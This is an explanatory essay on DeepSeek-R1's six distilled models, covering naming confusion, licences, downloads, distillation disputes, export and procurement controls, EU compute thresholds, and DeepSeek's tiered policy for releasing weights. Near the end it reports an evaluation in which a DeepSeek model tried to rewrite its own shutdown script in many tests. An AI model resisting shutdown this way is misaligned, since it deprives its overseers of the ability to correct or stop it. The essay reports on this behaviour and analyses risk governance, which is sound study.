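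Judged by behavior, the small models only partly resemble R1. All of them write reasoning traces in R1's style, but the Llama students score lower on tests and rarely give R1's stock answers on Chinese politics. The newer 8b also differs noticeably from its teacher, the full R1-0528. When Willison asked both to write code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, the full model's picture was much better. One picture from each is only anecdotal evidence, but it is consistent with the test scores.

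DeepSeek began all the models' names with "DeepSeek-R1", so the name is the only criterion for calling a model R1 that every one of them meets. It is also the least useful criterion. The name "deepseek-r1:8b" came to refer to a different model within a week, so anyone reporting a result needs to know which weights produced it.

韩 and colleagues go further and argue that the students are, strictly speaking, Qwen and Llama models with added reasoning ability, not DeepSeek models. That seems too strict, since DeepSeek did the final training and published the results. It is fair to call a student "a DeepSeek model distilled from R1", but not "R1".

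### Three sets of licence terms

The students' mixed origins also complicate their licensing. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek also expressly allows distillation from R1. The four Qwen students started from Qwen2.5 models under the similarly permissive Apache 2.0 licence, so they pose few problems. DeepSeek lists the 1.5B under MIT, while Unsloth AI's repackaged version, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B-GGUF*, carries the Apache licence, but the difference hardly matters for most users.

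Meta's licences for Llama 3.1 and 3.3 are stricter. Anyone who distributes a model built on Llama must include Meta's licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and start the model's name with "Llama". Users must also follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, and companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model need separate permission.

DeepSeek nevertheless marked the distilled 70B Llama model as MIT-licensed, and Willison doubted on release day that this was compatible with Meta's terms. DeepSeek's names for its two Llama-based models contain "Llama" but don't begin with it, and Ollama's short tags leave it out. DeepSeek can give away the rights to its own changes, but it is hard to see how it could waive Meta's conditions on the original. A cautious business would follow both licences. Ollama's *deepseek-r1:671b-fp16* page listed the original licence of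 each starting model beneath the MIT notice. When the May update came without a Llama version, Willison wondered whether the licence was one of the reasons.

### How widely people used them

In May 2025, Ollama's page for the 16-bit version of full R1, a 1.3-terabyte file that hardly anyone could have run, showed 44.2 million downloads. Ollama shows the combined total for all *deepseek-r1* versions on each version's page, so the figure does not show how many people chose each size. The total was 69 million around November 2025 and 78.2 million by March 2026, when it appeared on the *deepseek-r1:7b* page. By May 2026 it had reached 85 million, second in Ollama's library to Llama 3.1, which had 114.1 million.

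The first 44.2 million downloads came before the 8b tag changed, so they were all for models released in January. Nearly all were probably for the distilled models, because full R1 needs so much memory. The roughly 41 million downloads over the following year also include the newer Qwen3 model, whose share is unknown.

None of these figures is a count of people. One person may try four sizes in an afternoon, and automated systems can download the same file repeatedly. Counts for single models better show which ones people chose. In July 2026, DEV.co's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B* page, using data from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, showed 650,300 downloads of the smallest student in 30 days. The model was then a year and a half old, and much better small models were available.

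### Mistaken identity

The confusion affected measurements of R1's popularity almost at once. On 21 January 2025 the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025) used Ollama downloads to measure interest in R1 and found that it topped the daily chart. He called R1 a "massive" model, but most of those downloads were probably of small models that Alibaba or Meta had originally built.

Individual users made the same mistake. In the Hacker News discussion, one commenter was amazed to be running "this" on a three-year-old laptop, but the command in the post was for the 32B distilled model. Another asked which size of R1 would fit on a 24 GB graphics card, and a third explained that only the distilled models would.

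Some of the models can run on even smaller devices. In their slides, 韩 and colleagues list the Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, as suitable for the 1.5B student, so anyone who reports running "R1" on one has most likely run that model. They also warn against ever using the 1.5B or 8B for serious work. Willison passed on a report that the newer 8B model ran reasonably fast on an iPhone 16 Pro but reasoned for so long that the phone became very hot.

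The difference became a selling point in China, where buyers and sellers called full R1 满血版, the "full-blooded version", to distinguish it from the distilled models. Sixth Tone's *China's Small Vendors Try to Strike It Rich on DeepSeek* describes online sellers in February 2025 charging up to a few dozen yuan for local installations, which were typically smaller and less capable than the full model. Some sellers had sold more than a thousand copies, although the models were free.

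Some sellers made clear that they were offering distilled models, including the company behind 神灏云's *shenhao deepseek*, a package built on Ollama with four sizes from 7B to 70B. But the term "full-blooded" had no fixed meaning. The seller of *JunYun DeepSeek Solution* on AWS Marketplace used it for models without quantization. The guide *满血版DeepSeek本地部署全攻略* by da吃一鲸886 (2025) gave 7B and 13B models as examples, although DeepSeek never released a 13B R1.

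A blogger who accused many vendors of passing off distilled models as full R1 published a set of test questions in *DeepSeek满血版测试*, including geometry problems and a riddle about a Chinese character. According to the post, full R1 was the only one of the Chinese services tested that answered them all correctly. Such a test gives a useful hint at best, because a strong distilled model may get every question right by luck, full R1 can make mistakes, and a vendor can add web search, as the blogger acknowledges.

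The problem also affects more formal records. *Development and Deployment of DeepSeek‐Based Applications in Healthcare* lists the models that leading Chinese hospitals had installed. It gives "DeepSeek-R1 (671B)" for Peking Union Medical College Hospital but only "DeepSeek-R1" for the PLA General Hospital. The second entry could mean full R1 or a distilled model small enough to run on one graphics card, and someone assessing the hospital's system would need to know which.

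Research papers sometimes name a distilled model correctly but get its training history wrong. *ChatAD* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, January 2026) compares how well several models spot anomalies in data such as traffic counts. It describes the 7B student as enhanced by DeepSeek's reinforcement learning, and the 8B in similar terms, but DeepSeek used no reinforcement learning on either student.

In multi-turn conversations, the 7B student answered correctly 51.0% of the time, compared with 69.4% for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. A reader who trusted the mistaken description might conclude that reinforcement learning had damaged the model. A more likely explanation is that the student started as a mathematics model and was then trained almost entirely on single-turn questions and answers.

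DeepSeek and Ollama did publish the information people needed to avoid these mistakes. DeepSeek stated in its model card that it had fine-tuned existing models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 series, and each model's full name includes "Distill" and the base model's family. Ollama's page listed the full name beside each command and offered longer tags such as "8b-llama-distill-q4_K_M".

That is a good answer to a charge of deception but a weaker defence of the label, because people copied short commands from tutorials and forum posts without necessarily visiting the page. After May 2025, an old tutorial's command for the 8b model also no longer fetched the model its author had used. Ollama gives each file an identifying code, which for the newer 8b model is 6995872bfe4c. A user who records the code, or at least the full model name, can later tell which model gave an answer.

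## Whether the distilled models show that open weights cannot be controlled

The six distilled models are good evidence that nobody can withdraw open weights after release, because anyone can download the models, run them offline and pass them on. Control can also mean deciding who is able to train a strong model, who may release one or who may use it. The distilled models are much weaker evidence that these kinds of control are impossible, even though the computing used to make them cost DeepSeek an estimated $20,000 to $24,000.

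The argument that they are said to support has four premises:

1. Developers can copy reasoning ability cheaply.
2. The makers of strong models cannot stop others from training on their outputs.
3. Nobody can recall weights after publication.
4. The abilities that spread this way are dangerous.

### Copying is cheap, but someone must build the teacher

Training the 70B student took an estimated 2,500 to 3,800 GPU hours, the most of the six. A single server with eight GPUs could do that in two to three weeks. Limits on chip sales do little to prevent a training run of that size, because a small company can rent the server.

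But that money paid only for the last step, because DeepSeek already had a strong teacher and capable starting models. DeepSeek acknowledged that going beyond existing abilities may need larger base models and more reinforcement learning. A developer who only copies therefore has to wait for someone else to build a better model.

R1 did not persuade defenders of US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's low costs were roughly in line with the existing trend. He wrote that developers would spend the savings on training stronger models, and that AI better than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. On this view, access to chips still determines who leads, even if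 others can follow at low cost.

The distilled models fit Amodei's argument well, since none of them matched R1 on the main benchmarks. They also show its limit, because although chip controls can slow the training of teacher models, one developer that has enough chips and releases its model under a permissive licence can supply everyone else with training data. In January 2025 that developer was DeepSeek, a Chinese company, which had trained R1 on H800s, chips that Nvidia designed to comply with earlier US export rules. The US banned their sale to China in October 2023.

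### Keeping a teacher's outputs back

DeepSeek published R1's weights and allowed distillation rather than trying to withhold the model's outputs. Other developers soon shared large collections of R1's reasoning traces.

Developers of closed models have more ways to limit distillation. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning but hid the full trace, which is the kind of text DeepSeek used to train its distilled models to reason. Customers can still see the final answers and ask for a fully worked solution. OpenAI's terms also forbid customers to train competing models on its outputs. Developers can limit how much one account may request and refuse customers in particular countries.

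American developers say that DeepSeek got around such restrictions. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of collecting answers from its Claude models through fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes the advisory's central accusation, that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about this.

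Those quantities would be enough for distillation. DeepSeek trained its six distilled models on 800,000 samples containing about 4.3 billion tokens. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek alone is less than a fifth of that number of samples, but even the 1,000 worked solutions that Naseh and colleagues used made a measurable difference.

DeepSeek has answered part of the charge. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* reproduces a statement in which the company says it trained DeepSeek-V3-Base on ordinary web pages and e-books. It says some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from them indirectly, but it denies deliberately adding OpenAI-generated data in the last phase of pre-training. The statement concerns the base model, whereas distillation would more likely happen in later fine-tuning. It also addresses only OpenAI's models,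 so it does not settle Anthropic's complaint.

If the accusations are true, even developers of closed models struggle to keep their outputs out of a competitor's training data. But DeepSeek's own progress would also have depended partly on American models, which makes cheap copying look even less like a way to overtake the leaders.

### What governments can do after publication

By mid-2025, people had downloaded the deepseek-r1 family tens of millions of times from Ollama alone, and no authority could find and delete all those copies. In that narrow sense, the third premise is true. Governments have nevertheless tried several measures short of recall.

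Within two weeks of R1's release, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China and exports of American AI technology to China, with up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations. Downloading a distilled model from DeepSeek would probably have counted as an import, even though two of the six are versions of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, that DeepSeek fine-tuned. The bill has not become law. If it had, it could have deterred companies from using the models and American sites from offering them, but it would not have affected copies already downloaded in the United States.

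Other early measures targeted DeepSeek's app. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek* lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea as having blocked or banned it on government devices over its handling of data, while NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use DeepSeek. A ban on the app does not affect a local copy of the 14B student, and the concern about data handling does not apply to that copy because it sends no data to DeepSeek.

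#### The Homeland Security order

The US Department of Homeland Security went further and ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove those they have. The order dates from July 2026, but the department published it only in October, as Nagle (2026) reported in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*. It does not apply to national security systems, and an agency can request an exception with a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical function.

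The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", as quoted by Bot Mutiny. DeepSeek published the six distilled models itself, so an unaltered copy on an agency's computer is almost certainly covered. A contractor's document-search tool built around the 32B student probably is too. The hard case is a model that someone else trained on R1's answers, such as OpenThinker, which contains none of DeepSeek's parameters. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, say it is unclear whether the order reaches fine-tuned versions or models trained on DeepSeek's outputs. They ask whether agencies will have to give up Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training has long relied heavily on DeepSeek's models.

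A broad reading would be difficult to enforce, because a model's weights do not include a list of the models it learned from. Most of the department's reasons would not support it either. They concern servers in China, the personal data that DeepSeek collects from account holders, prompts sent to its applications, and security flaws in its iPhone app, none of which applies to a model running offline. The only stated risk that does apply is that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities.

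So the order does control use, but only within one group of organizations that the government can inspect and instruct. This has some value because the group includes a large customer and many of its suppliers. The order has no effect on hobbyists, foreign companies or criminals.

#### The EU's compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models and uses training compute to decide which models need the most scrutiny. It presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 add a lower figure, 10²³ operations, as a rough test of whether a model that generates language counts as general-purpose.

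Under the guidelines, people who modify a model also become providers if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If they cannot find out or estimate the original figure, they use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²² floating-point operations for a model without systemic risk.

| Item | Operations |
|---|---|
| EU presumption of systemic risk | 10²⁵ |
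| Training of DeepSeek-V3-Base | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| EU indication of a general-purpose model | 10²³ |
| Fallback threshold for modifiers | 3.3 × 10²² |
| Distilling the 70B student | 3.6–5.4 × 10²¹ |
| Distilling the 32B student | about 2 × 10²¹ |
| Distilling the 1.5B student | about 10²⁰ |

(The training figures are the estimates given earlier, from the rule of thumb 6 × parameters × tokens.)

Had these rules applied in January 2025, none of the six training runs would have come near the line. Even the fallback threshold is at least six times the compute of the largest. The main rule is far more lenient, as a short calculation shows. The student has the same number of parameters N as its starting model, so N cancels:

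compute for distillation / compute for the original = 6N × new tokens / (6N × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, so someone modifying the model would need about 6 trillion tokens to reach a third of that. Three passes over DeepSeek's training set come to about 13 billion tokens, less than 1/450 of the amount needed. Yet distillation on that scale more than doubled the 7B model's AIME 2024 score.

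The distilled models do expose a weakness in using training compute as a proxy for ability. The proxy is reasonable when a developer trains a model from scratch, but distillation adds ability through the data, and the teacher's training compute doesn't count toward the student's total. The Commission can partly close this gap by designating a model as a systemic risk on other grounds. It can also order a provider to withdraw or recall a model from the market. For published weights, such an order could remove the official download and perhaps get cooperative websites to delete their copies, but it could not remove the remaining copies.

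### How dangerous is what spreads?

The case for restricting open weights begins with the safeguards a company loses by releasing them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who downloads the weights avoids these controls and can fine-tune the model to undo any safety training. The company cannot reverse the release if it was a mistake. This matters little if the model is harmless, but it is a good reason to demand stronger evidence of safety before an open release than before a closed one.

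The ability also reaches consumer hardware quickly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in August 2025 that the best open models able to run on a single high-end gaming graphics card matched the best models of any kind from six to twelve months earlier. It cautioned that small models are more likely to be tuned to benchmarks, so the lag in practical use may be longer. The 32B distilled model was an early example of a short lag. Its 4-bit version fits on a 24 GB card, and in DeepSeek's tests the full-precision model beat OpenAI's o1-mini, then four months old, in mathematics, science and programming. But o1-mini was the smaller of OpenAI's two reasoning models, and quantization reduces accuracy somewhat.

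Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues argue in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that open models should instead be judged by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add beyond what people can already do with closed models or a search engine. They say that anyone who claims a release is dangerous should identify the threat, describe the existing risk and defences, and show what the model changes. They found that most of the earlier misuse studies they reviewed had skipped some of these steps.

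By that standard, the evidence against the six distilled models is thin. When Zhou and colleagues asked for help with cyberattacks, the 70B distilled model was only slightly less safe than the Llama model it was built from, which was already public. Their test measured whether the model gave unsafe answers, not whether those answers would have helped an attacker. The distilled models were best at competition mathematics and weak at recalling scientific knowledge, so they seem poorly suited to giving advice on weapons.

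Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that attempts to keep AI out of the wrong hands are brittle, because a single leak or permissive developer defeats them. They think governments would do better to build resilience, for example by fixing software flaws faster and strengthening the defences that keep malicious plans from causing harm. The distilled models are a fair example of the brittleness they describe.

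The marginal-risk test also has a weakness. Each new model may add only a little risk to what is already available, but over many releases the total can become unacceptable. An assessment of small models from January 2025 is also little guide to today's models. 程茜 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, observes that frontier models can now find vulnerabilities and complete complex network tasks on their own, while defenders' testing and response have not kept pace. If such abilities reach home computers within about a year, resilience will depend heavily on what defenders do in that time. Delaying the release of the most capable weights can give them longer to prepare, even if it cannot prevent the spread.

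### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

Open weights leave only control over release fully intact, since a developer can always decline to publish. Governments could take part in that decision. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed that companies get approval before sharing frontier AI models abroad, but Brand and Lambert note that the draft provides for automatic approval of open-source technology.

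On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set out its own conditions for releasing weights in a 12-page summary of its policy on systemic risk. The company still intends to publish weights, but it now approves their release separately from its online service, so a model may be cleared for the website while its weights stay unpublished. 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the approvals are separate because DeepSeek has less control over how people use a model once the weights are out, and the filters on its servers do not come with the download.

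The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, which includes models that copy themselves or resist shutdown. In each area, DeepSeek compares a new model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed ones, then assigns a tier.

| Tier | Position in a risk area | Condition for publishing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
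| L2 | At or above that model, below the closed frontier | Analysis of "red lines", mitigation, tests without safeguards, approval by the ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the closed frontier | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and committee approval |

According to 赵鹏超 (2026) in *DeepSeek为开源划分"门槛"*, DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area, not by its overall ranking. A model of average overall ability can therefore still face the stricter conditions if it has one dangerous speciality. The ethics committee has at least seven members, all from the company's own teams, with outside experts invited when needed.

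Before publishing any model, DeepSeek also tests it without the safeguards of its online service, because people who download the model would run it that way. Testing the online service alone can miss much of what a model does without those safeguards. In an outside evaluation a week earlier, the safety organization Concordia AI found that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's safeguards and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

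A small distilled model would usually be L1. If its teacher is already public, the student will normally be weaker than the teacher in every risk area, and DeepSeek can publish it after the standard checks. The January 2025 release is harder to classify because R1 and its students came out on the same day. The 32B student would have been L1 compared with R1, but it might have been L2 for cyberattacks compared with the models that were open the day before. It far outscored one of them, Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, on LiveCodeBench, though skill at programming contests may not be a good guide to skill at cyberattacks. The order in which DeepSeek approved the models could therefore have changed how much scrutiny the student got.

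The tiers also don't reflect how many people can run a model. Few people can run full R1 at home, while the 7B student runs on an ordinary laptop. A weaker model that far more people can use privately may add more risk than a stronger one that needs a server, but the weaker model counts as the safer release when each is compared with the strongest open model. DeepSeek records a model's marginal and cumulative contribution to each risk, according to 程茜, so its assessors could raise this point. They would be relying on judgement, since the policy sets no fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. The outlet also reports that the policy does not commit DeepSeek to publishing its full analysis of safety margins.

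The policy cannot apply to the six existing students. It classifies models that DeepSeek has developed but not yet released, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It also gives DeepSeek no control over students that other people train from its published models, which the MIT licence allows them to do without asking. If DeepSeek wants to limit what small models can learn from a teacher, it has to decide before it publishes the teacher, and the relevant tests include how much a student improves when trained on the teacher's traces.
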